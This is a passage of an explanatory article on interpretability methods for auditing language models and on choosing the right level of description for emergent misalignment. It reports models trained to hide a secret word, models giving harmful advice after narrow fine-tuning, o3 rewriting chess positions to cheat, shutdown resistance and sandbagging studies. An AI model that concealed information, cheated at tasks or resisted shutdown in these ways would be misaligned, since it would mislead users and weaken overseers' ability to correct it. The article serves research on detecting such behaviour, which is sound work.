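where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest loss is still 2, the same as with no description. Real activations are less symmetrical, but the example shows that the loss can ignore a correct general statement.

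### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check the claims in its descriptions against the source. The source supported thematic claims more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, a thematic claim was that the content concerned records of the Joseon dynasty, a more specific one was that the text named a figure called Jungjong, and the most specific was an alleged quotation. The false details were usually related to the passage. For example, one description mentioned the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a historical source that did not appear in the text.

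They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim did more than deleting an unrelated one. This helps explain why plausible errors survive training. The reconstructor can still use the wrong title because it indicates that the subject is Korean history. The differences were too noisy for deletion to work as a test of a single claim.

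Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often a claim about the final token appeared at the earlier ones.

Lek and colleagues found that between 76% and 93% of the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models were either contradicted by the source text or had no support in it. (An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false.) The descriptions were still very informative. A language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

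One passage explained that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the person's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave the full name as Kristopher Ellis, then the last name as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The description was right that the passage revealed a real name, but all three names were wrong. Because they contradicted each other, even a reader who couldn't see the source would have had reason to doubt them.

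Longer training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, an index that combined doubtful claims with writing faults rose as reconstruction improved. They also tried a different reward, based on how well a description helps remove noise from an activation. This reward accounts for the whole range of activations that a text could describe, rather than just their average. For Gemma 3 12B, it reduced the share of doubtful claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, with little change in how much the descriptions revealed about the source.

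Broad information about a text can be more dependable than details. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book, giving it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the questions. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions would add less for a model like that.

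### Why penalising errors can produce vagueness

One remedy is to penalise false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing did this from the start and got fewer false claims, but mainly because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. One source text was an announcement of a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The penalised NLA's description was of an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". This is more accurate but would fit many other announcements. If false claims are penalised and generic ones are not, a verbalizer can improve its score by becoming less specific.

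The researchers had more success with a short correction at the end of training. After 500 ordinary steps, they added 50 in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored each description from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score most, false claims lowered it most, and true but empty statements, such as that a text is about a topic, barely raised it. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the average vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

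### Generic answers from oracles

Oracles have the same two faults. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models. They probed a model's reasoning 77 times on 33 problems in areas such as geometry, physics and logic. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the oracles' answers vague or generic.

More specific answers were often wrong, though they sometimes matched the type of problem. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle mentioned the letters of the word BANANA, a standard exercise in the same kind of counting. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it repeatedly gave 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369.

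The largest test was on backtracking, where a model changes course in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer). At about 2,300 such points, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to change course. Only about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific.

Some of these successes may have come from text inversion. An oracle that has learned to predict neighbouring tokens can recover the nearby text from the activations and use it to answer, without detecting anything else about the model's state. Jakkli and colleagues therefore removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5% of the answers.

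They also edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the tokens at the probed position the same. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the probed tokens. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct change repeated a keyword from that position, so an answer can be specific and correct without revealing anything that isn't already in the text.

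Bauer and colleagues argue that some tests understate what oracles can do. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, which resulted in chance accuracy (50%) on a test for flattery. But the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case well, with an AUC of 0.83. On a backtracking test, the average correctness score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when the oracle received activations from the last 50 tokens instead of only the final one.

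### Training oracles to be more specific

Bauer and colleagues suspected that the original question-and-answer data encouraged vague answers. Many questions asked for details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, so the oracle had to guess. For their new data, a language model split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

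The researchers tested the oracles on AObench, their own set of tests. With the new data, activations from several layers, and stronger insertion of those activations, the chance-adjusted specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

The two scores did not always improve together. Bauer and colleagues report that the new questions at first led to more hallucinations, which they attribute to the answers being more specific. On a maths problem, "the model is doing arithmetic" will rarely count as a hallucination, but "the model is checking the units digit" will count whenever it is wrong. A rise in counted errors after such training may therefore mean that errors have become visible. Other changes reduced hallucinations without making the answers vaguer. Stronger insertion alone raised the hallucination score, where higher is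 better, from 79% to 85%, and hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the oracle received. The trade-off between specificity and accuracy depends partly on how much information the oracle can get from the activations.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Users can also filter the answers of an existing oracle. Bauer and colleagues used models trained to keep a secret word, as in the game of Taboo, and asked the oracle for the word ten times. They kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but kept only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would return 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, while the unfiltered oracle would return about 466 correct answers and 534 wrong ones. The filter is therefore more useful to an auditor who needs to rely on each answer than to one who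 wants many leads.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares ways of estimating whether an answer is right. It uses the same game with four oracles and 20 possible words. The AUC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy of the answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
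| Number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement over 20 free-text answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is useless. One oracle gave "100" almost every time. Agreement among sampled answers works much better, and with suitable randomness in the sampling, it came closer to a true probability than any other free-text measure.

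Scoring the candidates directly did best because it kept the oracle from answering with a more general word. In free text, almost every wrong answer named none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote words like "secret" or "password", often repeating one from the question. Such generic words take some of the probability that would otherwise go to the specific one. When Torrielli and colleagues scored only the 20 candidates, they found the right word in between a third and a half of these failed cases. The oracle can therefore give a vague answer even when it has more specific information.

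Outside this game, filtering answers by agreement could also favour generic statements over specific ones, because ten answers can easily agree that a model is "solving a problem". Agreement is better measured on the part of the answer that could be wrong.

### A secret word and a broad trait

In model diffing, researchers can subtract the original model's activation from the retrained model's and have an NLA describe the difference. NLAs are trained only on whole activations, so it wasn't obvious that they could describe differences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) first tested them on analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the analogies used the activations of the words themselves, 80–87% of descriptions across four models named the expected word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted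 one.

They then tested models that each hid one of 20 secret words. The prompts never referred to the word, but the descriptions of the differences revealed it for most of the models. The most revealing tokens came before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt (the model's general instructions).

Broader traits were harder to identify. Three Qwen models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice to take risks in extreme sports. An agent read each tool's output and wrote a hypothesis about the training, and each hypothesis received a grade from 1 to 5. The activation difference lens, one of the other tools, combines several ways of reading differences in activations, including amplifying them to change what the model writes. The agent in the last column saw no activations but could question both models.

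| Training | Activation difference lens | Oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The grades partly measure the level of abstraction. In an earlier study with the same grading scheme, Karvonen and colleagues gave a 2 for identifying the subject of the training, such as risky finance, and a higher grade only for noticing that the model was misaligned or that something was wrong with it. The NLA's average of 2.67 suggests that its texts often led the agent to the subject but less often to the harmful tendency.

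Blasi Núñez and colleagues found a likely reason in the texts, which usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". These labels recurred in nearly every description, while the subject of the training appeared only in some, so the agent treated the labels as the main finding. The original NLA training prompt included genre among its suggested features. A pattern learned in that training can thus obscure a disposition of the model under study, and a reader who trusts whatever recurs most will be misled.

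A text that gives one description of a behaviour may also leave out another. At most positions where the texts often named the secret word, they seldom used words about concealment, such as "hint" or "secret", and vice versa. For a Qwen model, training that rewarded the NLA for naming the word raised the rate of naming it by 26.4 percentage points on average across positions, but words about concealment became 9 points less common. For Gemma 3 12B, both became more common, by 4.2 and 9.4 points respectively. An auditor who got only "moon" from the Qwen model's NLA would know the secret word but might not realise that the model was hiding it.

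The number of tokens a description covers also matters. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer and longer stretches before giving them to an NLA. Secret words became steadily harder to recover, because the information was concentrated at the start of the model's answer. In another test, a model had presented a made-up result as real, and signs of this became easier to detect as the stretch grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage. A single token may be the best place to look for a word, but detecting a behaviour that runs through a passage requires a longer stretch.

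### What to believe and what to ask

If you have only one description of one token, you can trust only its theme, and even the theme needs a comparison. The word "book" appeared in descriptions of all of the secret-keeping models, whatever their secret was, so it didn't help identify any model's secret. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend comparing a model's descriptions with those of other retrained models. A theme is evidence about a particular model only if it is more common in that model's descriptions than in the others'.

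A detail deserves more trust if it recurs at neighbouring tokens and across repeated samples, is rare in the comparison descriptions, and isn't available from the question or the nearby text. Claims about the passage are the easiest to check, since you can read it. Claims about what the model believes or intends need separate evidence, such as the faulty training pairs that confirmed why Claude was answering in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their rules of thumb only on claims about the input text, so the rules may not hold for claims about a model's thinking.

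You can also ask an oracle to choose between specific answers that could be wrong, as in "Is the model about to recheck the algebra, the last digit or the sign?" This is less likely to produce a generic reply than "What is the model thinking about?", and you can compare the probabilities of the options instead of relying on the text. The method always picks an option, so the list has to include the true one. It is therefore better for testing suspicions than for finding new ones, but you can use an NLA, which needs no question, to find options for the list.

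The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an oracle's false answers were harder to recognise than an NLA's because the oracle could base them on the question. An oracle may also answer from what it learned in training. Jakkli and colleagues asked one whether a Chinese model was hiding information about politically sensitive events. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when given no activations. They recommend checking what an oracle answers without activations, and Bauer and colleagues suggest substituting activations from a different context. If the answer stays the same, it is not evidence about the model you are examining.

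## Deciding whether a narrow pattern belongs to a broader disposition

Suppose a model tells everyone who asks about their emergency savings to buy cryptocurrency. It may be reckless about money, give bad advice on any subject, or do harm in whatever task it gets. All three descriptions fit the answers seen so far, so you can only tell them apart with prompts for which they predict different behavior. You need a way to find those prompts and a rule for what belongs in a description.

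### Yablo's pigeon

Philosophers of causation call a cause proportional when it includes the details that make a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon that pecks only at red targets. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, "because it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since she would also have pecked at crimson. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since she ignores blue and green. The proportional explanation is "because it was red".

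Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, defines a proportional cause with a test called screening off. A possible cause $x$ screens off another, $y$, if the effect would still have happened had $x$ occurred without $y$. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie also pecks at red targets that aren't scarlet. A proportional cause must not be screened off by any more general cause it contains, and it must screen off every more specific cause that contains it. "Red" meets both conditions. "Scarlet" fails the first because red screens it off. "Coloured" fails the second because Sophie ignores coloured targets that aren't red, so it doesn't screen off red.

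Shapiro and Sober objected in 2012 that a true causal claim can break this rule. James Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, discusses their example, in which a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is more specific than it needs to be, but it would be odd to call it false. Woodward agrees, and replies that proportionality is a matter of degree, not a condition for truth. He distinguishes claims that are false because they assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as "any coloured target makes Sophie peck" does, from claims that are true but incomplete because they omit one that does, as the claim about scarlet does.

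Descriptions of models can be false or incomplete in the same ways, by being too broad or too narrow. Another critic, Bontly, argued that proportionality reflects how people use language, not causation. That objection matters less for descriptions of models, because people write them to give readers the right expectations.

The right level also depends on which cases the description has to cover. Caroline Touborg argues for understanding proportionality as relative to a domain of events. If Sophie, the pigeon trained to peck at red, only ever sees scarlet and blue targets, "scarlet" covers every target she pecks. Similarly, a bank whose chatbot answers only questions about savings loses little by describing it as reckless about money. A company that offers the same model to the public needs to know how it answers other questions.

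### Writing rival descriptions and testing them

Applying this to a model trained on risky financial advice starts with the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes 6,000 examples in which the assistant recommends, for instance, putting emergency funds into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. The next step is to write a narrow, a middle and a broad description that all fit such answers, then look for prompts where the descriptions imply different answers.

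| Test prompt | Narrow: gives risky advice about money | Middle: gives harmful advice on any subject | Broad: does harm in any kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should I keep my emergency fund? | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Can I go scuba diving without any training? | Normal | Harmful | Harmful |
| Summarise this article about diving accidents. | Normal | Normal | Harmful |

If the retrained model encourages untrained people to go diving and the original model doesn't, the narrow description is incomplete. If the retrained model's summaries are as accurate as the original's, the broad description is false. If both results hold, the middle description fits them, though another prompt could show that it needs to be divided further.

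The training data can suggest other rival explanations. In the first stage of training in that study, the users all said they were willing to take significant risks. A model trained on these examples might just take people at their word about risk. You could check this by asking the same financial questions without that statement.

A harmless answer counts against a description only if the prompt left room for a harmful one. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, point out that a question about a risky financial decision allows a plausible but harmful recommendation, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves little room for harm. They had a language model rate how much room for harm each prompt left, without seeing any answers. Retrained models gave more harmful answers to the prompts with higher ratings.

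You also need enough answers. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If the behaviour appears in 40% of answers ($r = 0.4$), ten answers are plenty, because the chance of missing it is only 0.6%. Kempf and colleagues found a 3.4% rate of harmful advice on ordinary prompts. At that rate, ten answers would all be harmless 71% of the time, and it would take 87 answers to bring the chance of missing the behaviour below 5%.

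The exact wording of a prompt can matter too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, which left the meaning largely unchanged. A language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The average score for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model tested. A test should therefore include several wordings of each prompt.

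### How far the harm spreads

Researchers have run tests like these on many models, and the narrow description is usually too narrow. They call the spread of harmful behaviour beyond a narrow set of bad examples emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it earlier in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

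Turner and colleagues then trained model organisms on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, the smallest had 0.5 billion parameters, and one with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data alone raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

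Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested which features of the training data cause this. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and trained copies of GPT-4o on each kind. They then tested the models on 44 prompts, including the one about scuba diving. Both kinds of wrong answer produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. The subject made little difference. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. So "wrong advice" describes the cause better than "wrong advice about cars", just as "red" does better than "scarlet" in Yablo's example.

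Most of those 44 prompts ask for advice or opinions, so they can't show whether the harm extends to other kinds of task. Askin and colleagues varied the subject and the task separately by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a copy of a model on bad answers for each of the 12 combinations and tested every copy on all 12. Harm usually spread most to prompts that shared the task of the training data, and changing the subject mattered less. Harm also carried over strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling people what to do.

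The task also affected how often answers were misaligned overall. For the model OLMo 3 7B, the average share of misaligned answers across the 12 combinations ranged from 24.2% after training on bad summaries to 62.7% after training on bad tutoring. It varied much less across the three subjects, from 45.5% to 47.9%.

The researchers saw a clearer version of the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt was a sequence of made-up steps, and each task was a rule for choosing some of them, with two permitted answers. They first trained the model to prefer one answer throughout, then retrained it to prefer the other for one task, choosing the first or last step, in one domain. The new preference rose by an average of 37 percentage points for that task across all domains, and by 41 and 34 points for two other tasks that also select steps by position.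 For five tasks with different structures, it changed by only 0 to 5 points. The best description of what this model learned is therefore broader than the trained task but much narrower than "prefers the other answer".

For each of 822 prompts, Li and colleagues calculated how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts, instead of sorting the prompts by task. The retrained model's answers tended to be less harmful when this distance was greater, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Both choices tend to strengthen the correlation, so harm on a single prompt is probably harder to predict. In the financial, medical and sports data, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer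 to the training prompts, so part of the correlation may arise because these prompts leave more room for harmful answers.

These results support describing a model trained on risky financial advice as one that gives harmful advice on many subjects and can also do harm in other tasks, though usually less often. This is a modified version of the middle description. Describing only the model's financial advice would leave out most of the danger, but saying that it does harm everywhere would be false.

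### Why models learn the broader lesson

Training examples about money contain no correct answers about medicine or diving, so nothing in them discourages a broader change. To confine the harm to finance, a model would have to learn both to give bad advice and to recognise when not to. Soligo and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues summarise, argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to get a narrower result, but found no strong runs that learned the training data as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

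To explain why GPT-4o became misaligned after training on bad answers, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the training on bad answers, amplified each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the retrained copies.

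Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Amplifying a bad character makes wrong advice about cars more likely, which is what the training rewards. But the character comes with other behaviour, so answers on other subjects change too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by amplifying single features.

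Even when a narrow pattern belongs to a broader disposition, it can be unclear which broad description is right. Several of the ten features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm, and a single answer that parodies bad advice can look malicious. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, and were more likely to recommend illegal actions, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. Calling both groups "evil" would hide these differences. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features become less active, and that making them more active again can realign the models. A description that mentions only a new bad character leaves out this loss of activity.

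Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models prompted to act evil. Distance from the training data predicted harm in the trained models (an average correlation of −0.75) but not in the prompted ones (−0.08). However, the second average combines correlations as different as +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for another, where the trend was as strong as after training.

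Two copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code, can both be described as misaligned, but the mechanisms appear to differ. In the medical-advice copy, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing a direction associated with misalignment from that copy's activations reduced the share to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding direction found in the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.3%.

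Further training can quickly remove misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and eliminated almost all of its misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. A claim about a model's disposition therefore applies only to the version tested, and needs retesting after later training.

### Old bird names and other side effects

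The broader lesson isn't always harmful. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley and colleagues reported under the name "weird generalization", in which models trained on outdated names for birds behaved as if they were living in the 19th century. The description "uses old names for birds" fits the training data perfectly, but it leaves out the more important change if the model also gives a date in the 1800s when asked what year it is.

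Political views can spread in a similar way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics. Its answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Side effects also occur in commercial development. Ye and colleagues mention that a set of business-skill data Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty.

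To get more examples, Ye and colleagues automated the search for such data. They produced 6,575 small datasets, each of which raised the rate of one of eight chosen behaviours in a small Qwen model, such as answering as if in the 19th century or recommending drunk driving. Machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Having people read the training data is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model.

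These effects are often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Of the datasets whose effect all three language models on a panel had predicted, 84% had the same effect on five other models, compared with 53% of those whose effect none of the three predicted. Testing a claim about what a dataset teaches therefore requires more than one training run, but a claim about one finished model can be tested on that model alone.

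### A new skill, or a new sense of when to use it

A broad change in behaviour can look like a new skill even when the model already had it. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length before they answer, and the base models they were built from. They sorted each reasoning model's reasoning sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or backtracking. They then looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would produce each type.

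The researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, while the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add and when. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have had most of the necessary skills.

The result depended on how the models were trained. Four of the models learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. Their hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems, with added directions on only about 5–12% of tokens. In one pair, the base model solved 69.5% of a set of school-level problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. Four other models learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and their hybrids closed only 11% of the gap.

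The timing and choice of directions mattered. In two reward-trained pairs, the hybrids closed about 77% of the gap on two tests, but only 20–28% when the researchers chose the type of reasoning at random. For the reward-trained models, "learned to backtrack" is therefore probably the wrong description, and "learned when to backtrack" is better. The models that learned by imitation may have gained new skills, but their low figure could also mean that the method failed to find the right directions.

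Harmful advice seems to be another case of an old skill used in new situations. When Li and colleagues told four original models to act evil, the average harmfulness score was 49.9 out of 100. After training on insecure code, the average was 27.7 without any such instruction. "Has learned to give harmful advice" would misdescribe this change, because the original models could already write harmful answers and the trained models now do so unasked.

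### When the narrower description is right

A model can pick up a word-level habit from training for a broad personality, but the habit doesn't show that the model has adopted that personality. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward for its "Nerdy" style. The prompt for that style asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. During training, the word "goblin" increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. According to OpenAI, later stages of training used answers containing the habit as examples, which reinforced it.

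The best-supported description is that the model mentions odd creatures in its metaphors, whether or not the user has chosen the Nerdy style. "Uses the word 'goblin' more" is too narrow because it leaves out the other creatures. Whatever caused the habit, "has become nerdy" would be justified only if the rest of the Nerdy personality had also spread, and OpenAI reports no test of whether the model had become more enthusiastic about science without the Nerdy prompt.

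A behaviour can also be consistent but confined to certain prompts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports a search for behaviours that models had learned in training and used in the wrong context. For each failure, the researchers wrote 20 versions of the prompt and sampled 100 answers to each. In nine experiments, small changes in phrasing made relatively little difference. For wrongful refusals, the failure rate was 100% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. A high failure rate across rewordings shows that a failure is systematic, but 20 versions of one request can't show that a model is over-cautious in general. Testing that would require different requests that are equally harmless.

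### Do trait words claim too much?

Words like "deceptive" and "malicious" suggest beliefs and intentions as well as behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of such words in research on whether models scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time, people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively, although nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

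Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in studies of AI. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and presented the result as a warning about models that deliberately underperform, but the model may have just been following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, because you can learn little about how an actor behaves off stage from a convincing performance as a gangster.

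Control conditions can help show whether a narrow pattern belongs to a broader disposition. Suppose a model sometimes keeps running when it has contradictory instructions about shutting down. A control condition would give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it is just as inconsistent there, "is inconsistent when instructions conflict" describes both cases, and "resists shutdown" is too narrow and needlessly alarming.

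Ye and colleagues may have found an example. By their measure, 67% of the datasets in their human study made the model more likely to resist shutdown, although they had designed most of those datasets to cause something else. They believe the training simply made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals. To test this, one could check whether the model also engages more with harmless questions it used to refuse.

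This criticism doesn't rule out trait words, and Summerfield and colleagues say that not all of it applies to every study. They accept, for example, that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. A strange move would be weaker evidence of cheating, since it might just be a mistake.

A trait word is useful if it leads readers to correct expectations that a plainer description wouldn't. Calling a model "malicious" suggests that it will also hide the harm it does or seek control when nobody has asked for advice. In Wang and colleagues' study, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Until someone has tested a particular model for concealment and a desire for control, "gives harmful advice on many subjects" is the safer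 description.

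## What human readers can do with descriptions at each level

A description can be accurate and still not help the reader. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of descriptions of a model with how well people could use them. The model, Qwen3-235B, was learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. Training rewarded it mainly for gaining territory, with a small bonus for each message it sent. Each description was a hypothesis about how the model's play changed over 25 training steps, for example that it used royal titles more often.

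### From single features to groups

The first method ran the game records through another model, Gemma 3 27B, and used an SAE to find features whose activity on the player's own text rose or fell during training. A language model then labelled each feature at three levels: the token pattern, the context and the player's behaviour. In one example from its prompt, the tokens were possessives such as "our" and "your", the context was alliance-building in diplomatic messages, and the behaviour was presenting a proposal as a partnership.

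The second method, Meta-Autointerp, combines these labels. The labelling model rates how interesting each feature is from 1 to 5, and the method drops those below 3. A language model then groups features that respond in similar contexts and capture similar behaviour, keeping those that rise during training separate from those that fall. For each group, it writes one hypothesis that includes typical words and contexts. For example, it combined four features, including ones for Napoleon and royal titles, into the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. The grouped description is more abstract than the original labels, but readers can still see which words to look for.

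In the third method, which used no SAE, a language model shortened each game record from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then summarised the shortened records from each training step. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and proposed hypotheses, for example that the player became more willing to take risks. The hypotheses tended to concern strategy over a whole game.

### The experts' favourites helped the judge least

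Three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They answered yes or no to two questions: whether the hypothesis helped them understand the training and was worth exploring, and whether they could easily apply it to new examples.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses helped an LLM judge. The judge had to identify which of two 250-token excerpts came earlier in training, once without the hypothesis and once with it. One excerpt came from the first five training steps and the other from the last five.

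| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated easy to apply | Significantly helped the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 90% (26 of 29) |
| Language-model summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 21% (3 of 14) |

The experts ranked the summaries first on both questions, but the summaries came last in the judge's results. Grouped features did well on both tests. Filtering out the dull ones accounts for only part of their advantage over single features. When the researchers applied the same filter to single features, a larger share of them helped the judge, but that share was still smaller than for the groups.

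The size of the gap is uncertain. The study prints three examples each for single features and summaries, and none of the six is statistically significant on its own. The average gain in accuracy was also almost the same for summaries (8.3 percentage points) and features (8.0), which is hard to reconcile with such different shares.

The choice of excerpts also made the test easier. To test a hypothesis that royal titles become more common, for example, the researchers chose a late excerpt with a strong example and a random early one. A judge could then answer correctly even if titles were equally common throughout training. With both excerpts chosen at random, the average gain for features fell only to 7.0 points, but the researchers reported no separate figure for grouped features.

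### What 32 readers did with 18 hypotheses

In the second user study, volunteers decided which excerpt in each of five pairs came later in training, then judged the same pairs again with a hypothesis. The study collected 277 responses from 32 volunteers. Seven of the 12 hypotheses from grouped features raised accuracy, compared with one of the six from summaries.

| Hypothesis about later play | Source | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
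|---|---|---|---|
| More talk of "my territory" and "your domain" | Grouped features | 100% | +52 |
| More aggression against Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| More imperial roleplay | Grouped features | 83% | +35 |
| More formal non-aggression pacts | Grouped features | 33% | −15 |
| More deception in diplomacy | Summaries | 25% | −23 |
| Fewer early eliminations | Summaries | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble with the order-submission tool | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

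The first and last rows show the largest gain and the largest loss among all 18. A reader can therefore be worse off with a hypothesis that experts would call worth exploring than with no hypothesis.

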